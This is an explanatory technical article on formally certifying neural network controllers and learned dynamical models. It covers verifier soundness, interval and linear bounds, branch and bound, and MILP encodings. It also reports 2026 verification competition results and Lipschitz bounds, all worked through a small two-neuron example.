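# Certifying robustness of neural network controllers and learned dynamical models

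## What a certificate for a neural network in a control loop claims

A control system keeps a machine or process near a desired condition by repeatedly measuring it and adjusting an input in response. Thermostats, autopilots and the balance control of a walking robot all work this way. The rule that turns a measurement into an input can be a short formula or a neural network trained on data or in simulation. A network can handle systems for which nobody has a good formula, but engineers can tell little from its weights about what it will do in a state that never came up in training. Certifying the network means proving that, for every state and every disturbance in a stated set, the network and the system it controls stay within limits or come to rest. The same kind of proof applies when a neural network fitted to measurements serves as a model of the physical system.

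### The parts of the loop

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as the position and speed of a vehicle. The input u is the quantity the controller can set, such as a steering angle. The plant is the physical system under control, and in discrete time a single update rule describes it:

x⁺ = f(x, u, w)

Here x⁺ is the state one time step later. The disturbance w is an unknown push, a gust of wind for instance, about which the engineer knows only that it lies in a bounded set W. The controller is a function u = π(x) from the measured state to the input. Substituting it into the plant removes u from the equation and leaves the closed loop, plant and controller together:

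x⁺ = f(x, π(x), w) = g(x, w)

One starting state and one sequence of disturbances produce one trajectory x₀, x₁, x₂, and so on.

These networks consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no neuron switches between the two cases, the whole network is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. Proofs take a lot of computation because neurons can switch. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) notes that a naive proof for n such neurons can split into 2ⁿ cases.

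A learned model is a function fitted to data that predicts the plant's next state from its current state and input. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) lists several forms, including neural differential equations, neural state space models, and Koopman models, which describe a nonlinear system by a linear rule in transformed coordinates. It also notes that ordinary training of a deep Koopman model does not guarantee stable dynamics, so the model may diverge even when the plant settles. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a network as f in one example, where the next state is x plus 0.1 times the network's output. A proof about a loop with such an f applies to the model, and whether it also holds for the plant depends on the model's error.

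### A loop small enough to check by hand

The following loop has one state variable and two neurons, and it serves as the worked example throughout:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with |w| ≤ d

u = 1 − ReLU(0.8x + 1) + ReLU(0.8x − 1)

We leave the bound d as a symbol for now because we also want to find out how much disturbance the loop can tolerate. The neurons switch at x = −1.25 and x = 1.25, where 0.8x + 1 and 0.8x − 1 cross zero, so there are three cases.

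| State | ReLU(0.8x + 1) | ReLU(0.8x − 1) | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −1.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1.25 ≤ x ≤ 1.25 | 0.8x + 1 | 0 | −0.8x |
| x ≥ 1.25 | 0.8x + 1 | 0.8x − 1 | −1 |

So the network computes −0.8x, limited to the range from −1 to 1. Its output opposes the deviation and grows in proportion to it until it reaches the limit, like the output of a motor with limited torque.

The plant is unstable without control. With u = 0 and w = 0, the state grows by a factor of 1.2 at every step, so a deviation of 1 becomes 6.19 after ten steps. With the controller and no disturbance, a state starting at x = 2 shrinks to 1.4, 0.68, 0.27 and then 0.11, but one starting at x = 10 grows to 11, 12.2 and then 13.64.

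### Why testing does not settle the matter

A simulation follows one trajectory, but any interval contains infinitely many starting states, and w can take a new value at each time step. An engineer who simulated the small loop only from states between −2 and 2 would see it settle every time and learn nothing about x = 10. A plot would quickly show this gap in testing for a system with one state variable, but might not show it at all for one with seven inputs and a rare failure.

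The standard example of the second situation is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype stores its turn advisories in 45 ReLU networks. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) simulated a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters for each of two settings. In the setting where the vertical separation between the aircraft shrank during the encounter, they found an average of 0.07 near-collisions per batch, or roughly seven in 150 million runs. The system's own aircraft flew no faster than 343 feet per second in any of these near-collisions. Bak and Tran found a case at 964 feet per second by searching backwards from the collision states.

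Sampling has the same weakness when engineers use it to build a proof. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, stress that a function trained to meet a stability condition at sampled points may still break it between them. What closes the gap is a verifier, a program that takes a claim about a whole set and answers "holds", "violated" or "unknown". Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, define the two properties by which people judge such programs:

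- A verifier is sound if the claim is true whenever the answer is "holds".
- A verifier is complete if it never answers "unknown", and the claim is false whenever the answer is "violated".

They list termination, an answer after finitely many steps, separately. A verifier with all three properties always gives the right answer.

Suppose a sound verifier computes that the small network's output lies between −1.6 and 1.6 on an interval where the true range is −1 to 1. This bound is correct and proves |u| ≤ 2, but the verifier must return "unknown" for |u| ≤ 1, even though that claim is also true. A violation found by faithful simulation is real, but a program that returned "holds" after many runs without a violation would be unsound. A certificate must come from a sound verifier, even if that verifier is incomplete. The scoring of the annual verification contest reflects this: *The 7th International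 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown", and a deduction of 150 for a wrong answer. Completeness requires more computing time. Katz and colleagues showed that deciding even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential computing time in the worst case.

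### The claims

**Output robustness.** This claim concerns the network alone. For a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, it reads

∀ x ∈ X: π(x) ∈ Y

Liu and colleagues treat robustness as the special case in which X is the set of all points within a distance ε of one input x₀. For an image classifier, Y contains the outputs that give the same label as x₀. For a controller, Y would contain the control inputs u close to π(x₀). The table above proves one such claim for the small network, that |π(x)| ≤ 1 for every real x.

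**Invariance.** Here the claim is that the loop respects a constraint for all time. With C the set of permitted states and S a set of starting states,

∀ x₀ ∈ S, ∀ w₀, w₁, … ∈ W, ∀ k ≥ 0: x_k ∈ C

To prove that the state stays in S at every time step, it is enough to check one step, if S is well chosen. If S lies inside C, and g(x, w) ∈ S for every x ∈ S and every w ∈ W, then a state that starts in S is still in S after one step and, by induction, after every later step, so it never leaves C. A set with this one-step property is called robustly positively invariant (RPI), and the hard part is finding one.

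**Convergence.** Take w = 0 and let the origin be an equilibrium, a state that the loop does not leave on its own. Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use the standard definition of asymptotic stability, which has two parts. With R a set of starting states around the origin, they read

∀ ε > 0 ∃ δ > 0 ∀ x₀: |x₀| < δ ⇒ ∀ k ≥ 0: |x_k| < ε

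∀ x₀ ∈ R: x_k → 0 as k → ∞

The upper line rules out a loop that eventually returns to the origin but first moves far away from it, however close it started. The largest possible R is the region of attraction, and certificates usually establish only a smaller set inside it. The common tool is a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the origin, positive elsewhere, and decreases at each step, so V(g(x)) < V(x). A trajectory can leave a region while V is still decreasing, so a decrease throughout the region does not guarantee that all of it belongs to R. Chen and colleagues therefore keep only a set of the form V(x) ≤ α that fits entirely inside the region. This claim requires the disturbance to vanish because a persistent disturbance moves the resting point. For example, a constant w = 0.3 holds the state of the small loop at 0.5.

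**Finite-time safety.** With I the set of initial states, T a number of steps and A_k the unsafe states at step k, the claim is

∀ x₀ ∈ I, ∀ w₀, …, w_{T−1} ∈ W, ∀ k ∈ {0, …, T}: x_k ∉ A_k

*Closing the Loop* (2026) defines a neural feedback system with these ingredients and a goal set for tasks where the state must reach a given region. A_k can vary with k to allow for moving obstacles.

An invariant set that contains I and avoids every unsafe state gives finite-time safety for any T. Safety up to one particular T does not imply that such a set exists. For example, if the uncontrolled plant x⁺ = 1.2x starts between −1 and 1, its state stays below 3 in absolute value for six steps but can exceed 3 on the seventh. Invariance also does not imply convergence. Under the loop x⁺ = −x, a state that starts between −1 and 1 stays there forever, but it never settles unless it starts at 0. Convergence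 alone does not guarantee that the constraints hold along the way, since a car can cross the kerb before it returns to the centre of its lane.

Engineers still settle for finite horizons because of feedback. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) explains that the network's output influences its next input, so any slack in a bound on the output carries into the next step and compounds. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug delivery system, says this accumulation prevents tools that propagate sets of states forward from reaching an unbounded horizon, and points to invariance proofs as the alternative.

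### Why a claim about the network is not a claim about the loop

Output robustness cannot imply any of the other claims, because its formula contains neither the plant f nor the time k. If the small network is connected to a different plant, x⁺ = 0.5x + u, and the state starts at x = 10, the next states are 4, 1, −0.3 and 0.09. With the original plant, the state diverges from the same start. Every true statement about the network's outputs holds in both cases, so no such statement can distinguish the two loops.

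ACAS Xu shows the same thing at full scale. Katz and colleagues proved, for instance, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Bak and Tran then modeled the networks together with the aircraft dynamics, under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight. They usually found a near-collision in under a minute of computing. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back in. When they restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the system safe by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. That proof covers a version of the system that rounds the state to a grid before the networks receive it, and Bak and Tran state that it does not extend to the original.

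Output claims are still useful for reasoning about the closed loop. Substituting a bound on u over a set of states into f gives a bound on the next state. *Vancomycert* describes a method called VerSAILLE that uses knowledge of the plant to choose Y. It starts from a set of control actions already proved safe for the plant and derives a specification for the network from that set. Any network that meets the specification is then safe for unlimited time.

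For the small loop, the claims leave a number of things to work out:

- How tightly can a method bound u over an interval of states, if it has to work from the weights and cannot consult the table?
- How far can u move when the measurement of x is slightly wrong?
- A start at 2 settles and a start at 10 does not. Where is the boundary, and what would prove it?
- How large can d be before no bounded set of states holds the loop?
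- Which states can the loop occupy after five steps from a given interval?
- If the factor 1.2 is an estimate from data, how wrong can it be before a proof about the loop stops applying to the plant?

### Where the methods come from

Everett traces neural networks in control back to the 1960s, with a surge of interest in the 1980s and 1990s. Suykens, De Moor and Vandewalle (1994), in *Nonlinear system identification using neural state space models*, were already fitting networks to data in a form meant for robust control design. Tanaka (1996), in *An approach to stability criteria of neural-network control systems*, represented the network as a family of linear systems and used that family to derive Lyapunov conditions for the feedback loop. Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor (1997), in *NLq theory*, worked with sufficient conditions for global asymptotic stability of recurrent networks. A sufficient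 condition is sound in the sense above but not complete, since a network that fails it may still be stable.

Later work on network verification grew out of a different concern, mainly that tiny changes to an input could flip a network's answer, and much of it dealt with image classifiers. Katz and colleagues report that before Reluplex, dedicated tools could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, whereas the ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each. The annual verification competition began in 2020. For some time this literature did not address control loops, and the survey by Liu and colleagues lists closed-loop safety and stability among the topics it does not cover.

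The two lines of work began to merge around 2019, when Ivanov and colleagues presented Verisig. As Bak and Tran describe it, Verisig rewrites a network with smooth activations as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete switches, so that an existing tool for hybrid systems can analyze the network and plant together. A year later Chen and colleagues paired a program that proposes Lyapunov functions with a verifier that either confirms each proposal or returns a state where it fails. By 2026 combining the two lines was routine enough that Li and colleagues wrote a tutorial on using α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won that year's competition, for control problems. Verification is still hard in the worst case. Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking a Lyapunov function given as a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, the same class of difficulty as proving that a network has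 no counterexample.

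## Bounding a network's output over a set of inputs

To prove a claim about a network's output, a verifier has to bound that output over every point of the input set at once. For the small network, the table of three cases already gives the answer. As x goes from 0 to 2, u falls from 0, reaches −1 at x = 1.25 and stays there, so the true range is −1 to 0. Nobody can write out such a table for a network with hundreds of neurons. The methods below use only the weights, and the interval from 0 to 2 shows how much precision each of them gives up. It helps to name the values inside the network:

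z₁ = 0.8x + 1, a₁ = ReLU(z₁)

z₂ = 0.8x − 1, a₂ = ReLU(z₂)

u = 1 − a₁ + a₂

### Interval propagation

The cheapest method carries one lower and one upper bound per neuron through the network, layer by layer. If the values a entering a layer lie between ℓ and h, and the layer computes z = Wa + b, then

W⁺ℓ + W⁻h + b ≤ z ≤ W⁺h + W⁻ℓ + b

Here W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by a negative weight turns an upper bound into a lower one, so h appears on the left. ReLU is nondecreasing, so it maps the endpoints of an interval to the endpoints of the resulting interval.

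| Value | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 2.6 |
| z₂ | −1 | 0.6 |
| a₁ | 1 | 2.6 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.6 |
| u | −1.6 | 0.6 |

The bounds on u are sound but more than twice as wide as the true range, and all of the extra width comes from the last row. There, the interval calculation treats a₁ and a₂ as independent, although both neurons receive the same x. The lower bound of −1.6 requires a₁ = 2.6, which happens only at x = 2, and a₂ = 0, which happens only for x up to 1.25.

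### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of x by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of constants. The lines depend on the range ℓ ≤ z ≤ h of the neuron's input:

| Range of z | Bounds on ReLU(z) |
|---|---|
| h ≤ 0 | exactly 0 |
| ℓ ≥ 0 | exactly z |
| ℓ < 0 < h | αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − ℓ)/(h − ℓ), for any α from 0 to 1 |

If a neuron's input range does not cross zero, the neuron is decided and its bounds are exact. Otherwise it is undecided, and its bounds are looser. The upper bound is the line through (ℓ, 0) and (h, h), where ℓ and h are the ends of the range, and the lower bound is a line through the origin with slope α. For network inputs from 0 to 2, z₁ stays positive and z₂ ranges from −1 to 0.6, so only the second neuron is undecided.

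Li and colleagues describe how the verifier combines these lines, working backwards from the output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. For a lower bound, replace each neuron that has a positive weight by its lower line and each neuron that has a negative weight by its upper line. For an upper bound, do the opposite.
3. Substitute z = Wa + b to move back one layer, and collect the coefficients.
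4. Repeat until only x is left. Then take, for each input, the end of its range that makes the expression smallest (or largest, for an upper bound).

In the small network a₁ equals z₁, so u = 1 − (0.8x + 1) + a₂ = −0.8x + a₂. With α = 0 the lower line is a₂ ≥ 0, which gives u ≥ −0.8x ≥ −1.6. The upper line is a₂ ≤ 0.6(z₂ + 1)/1.6 = 0.3x, which gives u ≤ −0.5x ≤ 0. CROWN therefore returns the interval [−1.6, 0]. The upper bound is now exact because CROWN combines the terms in x before substituting the bounds on x.

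The method needs ℓ and h for every hidden neuron before it can start. To get these values, Li and colleagues recommend running the same procedure on each hidden neuron as if it were the output, which they call the simplest and tightest option. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

### Choosing the lower slope

If α stays a symbol, the lower bound is u ≥ −0.8x + α(0.8x − 1). Its minimum on the interval is −1.6 + 0.6α, at x = 2. Raising α therefore tightens the bound, and α = 1 gives −1, the true minimum. Together with the upper line, this gives the exact range.

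Choosing the slope that best fits the second neuron alone would have given a worse bound on u. The area between that neuron's lower and upper lines is 0.48 for α = 0 and 0.80 for α = 1, so α = 0 fits the ReLU more closely, but α = 1 gives the better bound. This is why α-CROWN treats the slopes of all undecided neurons as variables and adjusts them by gradient ascent on the output bound itself. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition version tunes the bounds on the hidden layers at the same time. Any slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so the optimiser can stop early or get stuck without invalidating the proof.

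A good slope is not always enough. On the wider interval from −2 to 2 both neurons are undecided, and plain intervals give −1.6 to 1.6. The upper line for the first neuron is a₁ ≤ 0.65x + 1.3, so linear bounds give

u ≥ −0.3 − 0.65x + α(0.8x − 1)

At x = 2 the right-hand side is −1.6 + 0.6α, and at x = −2 it is 1 − 2.6α. The smaller of these two values is largest at α = 0.8125, where both are −1.1125. This is the best lower bound, and by symmetry the best upper bound is 1.1125. These bounds prove that |u| ≤ 1.2 on the interval, but they are too loose to prove that |u| ≤ 1, which is also true.

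### Branch and bound

To close such a gap, a verifier splits the problem into parts and bounds each part separately. Splitting the interval from 0 to 2 at x = 1.25 fixes whether the second neuron is active on each side. On the left, a₂ = 0 and u = −0.8x, which lies between −1 and 0. On the right, a₂ = 0.8x − 1, so the terms in x cancel and u = −1. Both results are exact, and neither requires choosing a slope.

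The best places to split the input set are not known in advance, so the loop that Li and colleagues describe chooses them as it runs. It keeps a list of boxes that still need a proof, computes bounds on each box, removes the boxes where the bounds prove the claim, and halves the rest. The simplest rule is to halve the longest side. It usually works better to multiply the length of each side by the size of that input's coefficient in the linear bound, and halve the side with the largest product. The tool returns "holds" once the list is empty and "unknown" if time runs out. Before and during the loop, it also searches for a counterexample by following gradients. Much of the method's speed comes from using a graphics processor, which can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once.

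The quality of the bounds still matters after splitting. On any piece of width q within [1.25, 2], plain intervals give the lower bound −1 − 0.8q. This is below −1 for every positive q, so no amount of splitting will prove u ≥ −1. Intervals can prove the weaker claim u ≥ −1.01, but they need 60 equal pieces between 1.25 and 2, whereas linear bounds need only one.

Splitting the input box works well for a handful of inputs but not for the thousands of pixels in an image. With that many inputs, it is often better to split on a neuron, with one branch assuming z₂ ≤ 0 and the other z₂ ≥ 0. Only undecided neurons need a split, so n of them produce at most 2ⁿ branches. PyRAT, a verifier from the French institute CEA-List, splits on inputs for small networks and on neurons for larger ReLU networks.

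Splitting on a neuron has a complication. The backward pass minimises over the whole input box, including points that the branch has excluded. In the branch z₂ ≤ 0 we have u = −0.8x, whose minimum over the box is still −1.6, at x = 2, where z₂ is positive. β-CROWN brings the assumption back into the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0:

u ≥ min over 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 of [−0.8x + β(0.8x − 1)]

Wherever z₂ ≤ 0, the added term is zero or negative, so it cannot raise the bound above the true value of u. At the excluded points it is positive and raises an expression that was too low. With β = 1, the bracket equals −1 for every x, which is the exact minimum. Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so gradient ascent can adjust the multipliers together with the slopes. The verifier α,β-CROWN is named after the slopes (α) and multipliers (β).

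### The exact encoding

An older approach hands the whole problem to a general solver for mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided neuron a = ReLU(z) with ℓ ≤ z ≤ h gets one variable s that is either 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ hs, a ≤ z − ℓ(1 − s)

If s = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force a = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. If s = 0, the first and third force a = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. These are the two cases of ReLU, so the constraints represent it exactly. Minimising u subject to the constraints for every neuron gives the true minimum, −1 on both of the intervals used above.

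The solver has its own form of branch and bound. It first lets s take any value between 0 and 1, and eliminating s from the inequalities then leaves

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ h(z − ℓ)/(h − ℓ)

This combines CROWN's upper line with both extreme lower lines. On the interval from −2 to 2, the resulting linear program reaches its minimum at x = 1.25. The minimum is −1.1125, the same value that the best slope α gave. The solver then fixes s to 0 or 1, one neuron at a time. The constants ℓ and h appear in the constraints, so loose values weaken the relaxation at every step. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN also uses this encoding for smaller networks and takes the constants from α-CROWN.

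### Why the exact problem is hard

Katz and colleagues obtained their NP-completeness result by translating instances of 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into networks. Each instance is a list of clauses such as "p₁ or not p₂ or p₃", and the question is whether some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies every clause.

The translation gives each variable pᵢ an input xᵢ between 0 and 1. The example clause becomes the neuron ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃). When all inputs are 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. To rule out other inputs, the network also computes xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) for each variable, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all the clause neurons and all these extra terms zero. A fast and exact verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which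 no known algorithm does in every case.

The other half of the proof shows that the problem is in NP. Once the on/off state of each neuron is given, checking for a violation only requires solving a linear program, which takes polynomial time. Together with NP-hardness, this makes the problem NP-complete.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and practical instances can be much easier. One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition consists of 100 networks built in this way from random formulas with 2 to 100 variables, and four tools decided all 100.

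### The 2026 competition

Each instance in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits within one benchmark can total at most six hours. Ladner and colleagues ran the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and each team chose a type with or without a graphics processor. A tool that reports "violated" must supply an input that violates the property, which the organizers then run through a reference implementation. Tools get no extra points for finishing faster within the time limit.

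On each benchmark, the best tool receives a score of 100 and the others a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so penalties can outweigh a good result. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 instances in a sentence-classification benchmark, but 86 penalised answers reduced its total to −3,270 points and its benchmark score to zero.

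The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, so a tool that came first everywhere would have scored 2,400. Thirteen tools took part, and these are the first six and the ninth:

| Place | Tool | Main technique | Score | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | several kinds of bounds, MILP, branch and bound | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
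| 3 | PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | clause learning from logic solvers, combined with bounds | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | star sets | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| 6 | CORA | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | CROWN and α-CROWN, no splitting | 665.3 | 1,551 |

Zonotopes and star sets are families of geometric shapes that, like linear bounds, preserve how different neurons depend on the same input. α,β-CROWN also won the smaller extended track, with the full 600 points. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, received no penalties in the regular track.

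### ACAS Xu and the sizes that are now routine

The oldest common benchmark is ACAS Xu. It has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Five inputs describe the encounter between two aircraft, and the smallest of the five outputs determines the turn advisory. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more apply to one network each, which makes 186 instances. In the original experiments, verification took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, each instance had a time limit of 116 seconds.

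Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give the results for the year before, under stricter of two rules for accepting counterexamples. The numbers of solved instances compare as follows:

| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 185 | 186 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 186 |
| CORA | 183 | 184 |
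| NeuralSAT | 186 | 183 |
| nnenum | 186 | 183 |
| NNV | 110 | 177 |
| SuperSimple | did not enter | 92 |

Of the benchmark's 186 properties, 139 hold and 47 do not. In 2026, NeuralSAT and nnenum each proved all 139 and missed three of the 47 counterexamples. The benchmark no longer distinguishes well between the leading tools. PyRAT proved each of the first 45 instances in under three seconds.

SuperSimple's result gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. Its developer wrote it as a baseline, and with linear bounds on the undivided input set it proved 54 of the 139 true properties. It could not prove the other 85 this way, even though these networks are small by current standards.

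Results on other benchmarks show how far the methods reach beyond ACAS Xu:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 of 150 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
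| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 129 of 200 instances on the same CIFAR-100 networks. In 2026, the tool ACT answered "holds" on all 200 transformer instances. The transformer benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the contest was unlikely to expose a wrong answer.

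The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its properties let only a single pixel vary, which leaves few neurons undecided. The transformers are tiny, but their attention layers contain nonlinear functions that are harder to bound than ReLU. The ReluSplitter benchmark isolates the effect of undecided neurons by rewriting a network to compute the same function with more of them, which makes the same property harder to prove.

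As a rough guide, bounding the output of a ReLU network with several hundred neurons and a few inputs is now routine and often takes a few seconds per query. Verifiers often succeed on fully connected and convolutional networks with up to about a million parameters, but this depends on the size of the input set and on how the network was trained. Many controllers are much smaller than that, and the networks in the competition's two benchmarks on control certificates have at most about 4,000 parameters.

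### One evaluation, not a trajectory

Ladner and colleagues distinguish open-loop verification, which concerns a network's outputs and is what the competition mainly tests, from closed-loop verification, where the network controls a system over time. An open-loop proof covers one evaluation of the network, and even an exact output range can be a poor starting point for tracking the system's state to the next step.

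In the small loop with w = 0 and x between 0 and 2, the exact range of u is −1 to 0, and 1.2x lies between 0 and 2.4. Adding the two ranges gives a next state between −1 and 2.4, while the true range is 0 to 1.4. The sum is too wide because the range of u doesn't show which u belongs to which x.

A verifier can avoid this loss by bounding the next state directly, with plant and network in one expression. With α = 0, the lower bound is x⁺ ≥ 1.2x − 0.8x = 0.4x ≥ 0 and the upper bound is x⁺ ≤ 1.2x − 0.5x = 0.7x ≤ 1.4, so the interval [0, 1.4] is exact. With α = 1, the slope that made the bound on u exact, the same calculation gives only x⁺ ≥ −1.

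## Sensitivity and Lipschitz constants of a network

A controller acts on a measured state, and measurements contain errors. If the true state is 1 and the sensor reads 1.1, the network receives 1.1. The network's Lipschitz constant bounds how much this error can change the output u, because it limits how fast the output can change with the input. The output range over a set of states does not show how much u changes with the error.

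### Global and local constants

The Lipschitz constant of a function f on a set X is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x, y ∈ X

The norms here are Euclidean. The constant is global if X contains every possible input, and local if X is smaller, such as a box around an operating point.

For a differentiable function on a convex set, the Lipschitz constant L is the supremum of ‖J(x)‖, where the Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The norm ‖J(x)‖ is the Jacobian's largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it stretches a small change in x. ReLU has no derivative at zero, so *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) covers such points with Clarke's generalised derivative, the set of limits of nearby derivatives and all weighted averages of them.

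A ReLU network with one hidden layer has the Jacobian J(x) = W₂D(x)W₁. Here W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices, and D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. For the small network this gives

J(x) = 0.8(s₂ − s₁), with sᵢ = 1 if neuron i is active and 0 otherwise

The slope of u is −0.8 between −1.25 and 1.25 and zero outside, so the global Lipschitz constant is 0.8. A sensor error of 0.1 therefore changes u by at most 0.08. On the interval from 2 to 5, the local Lipschitz constant is 0.

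A Lipschitz constant measures sensitivity over all pairs of inputs, regardless of which outputs are acceptable. Output robustness at a point x₀ requires only that inputs near x₀ produce acceptable outputs. A network can therefore be robust at x₀ and still have a huge Lipschitz constant, for example if its output jumps between two acceptable values.

### The certified radius

A Lipschitz bound L on the controller π certifies robustness at every point x₀. If the control u = π(x) must stay within τ of π(x₀), then τ/L is a certified radius, because ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ τ/L implies ‖π(x) − π(x₀)‖ ≤ L · τ/L = τ.

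With τ = 0.2 and L = 0.8, the certified radius for the small network is 0.25. This is exact at x₀ = 1, because u rises from −0.8 to −0.6 as x falls to 0.75. The network is flat near x₀ = 2, and u changes by 0.2 only once x falls to 1, so the true radius there is 1, four times the certified one. Using an upper bound on L instead gives a smaller radius that is still sound.

For a classifier, the label changes when another score overtakes the highest one. Let m be the lead of the highest score over the runner-up. The difference between two scores changes by at most √2 times the change in the whole score vector, which gives the radius

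r = m / (√2 L)

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) derives this condition from the distance between the score vector and the nearest decision boundary. The condition also applies to controllers that choose from a list of actions, such as ACAS Xu, which chooses among five advisories.

The choice of norm matters when there are many inputs. A sensor specification often limits the error in each component to δ, so the Euclidean length of an error in n components can reach √n · δ. This is 2.2δ for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and 28δ for an image of 784 pixels.

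### The product of layer norms

Finding the exact constant is NP-hard, so most methods compute an upper bound. The simplest one multiplies the norms of the weight matrices:

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … 

The product of the layers' norms bounds the network's Lipschitz constant because ReLU never increases the distance between two values. In *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Syed and Hu (2025) call this arguably the most popular bound for large networks, since computing each norm takes only repeated matrix-vector multiplication. In the small network, ‖W₁‖ = 0.8√2 and ‖W₂‖ = √2, so the product is 1.6, twice the true constant.

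The error in the product bound can compound from layer to layer. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which the bound was too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰. The largest factor was for a random network with 100 layers.

Part of this looseness depends only on how the weights are written down. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, the network computes the same function, but the product of norms changes. Kuang and colleagues searched for the best scaling of a three-layer network with 100 neurons per layer, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST:

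| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 26.78 | not reported |
| Product after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE, a semidefinite method described below | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

Rescaling achieved a little over half of the improvement in about a tenth of the time. It does not help the small network, because the product can never fall below the sum of |incoming weight × outgoing weight| over all neurons, which is already 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

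### Where the factor of two went

The product of norms uses only the fact that each neuron's slope lies between −1 and 1, so it has to cover the case s₂ = 1 and s₁ = −1, where J = 0.8(s₂ − s₁) would be 1.6. But ReLU never decreases, so its slope lies between 0 and 1, and J stays between −0.8 and 0.8. When x rises, each neuron's output rises or stays constant. The outgoing weights have opposite signs, so the two neurons' effects on u can cancel but never add up.

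LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, puts this fact into a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex optimisation problem with a constraint on the eigenvalues of a matrix. For any two inputs, let Δx be the difference between them and Δzᵢ and Δaᵢ the resulting differences before and after neuron i. The slope restriction 0 ≤ Δaᵢ/Δzᵢ ≤ 1 is equivalent, after multiplying out, to the quadratic constraint

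Δaᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δaᵢ) ≥ 0

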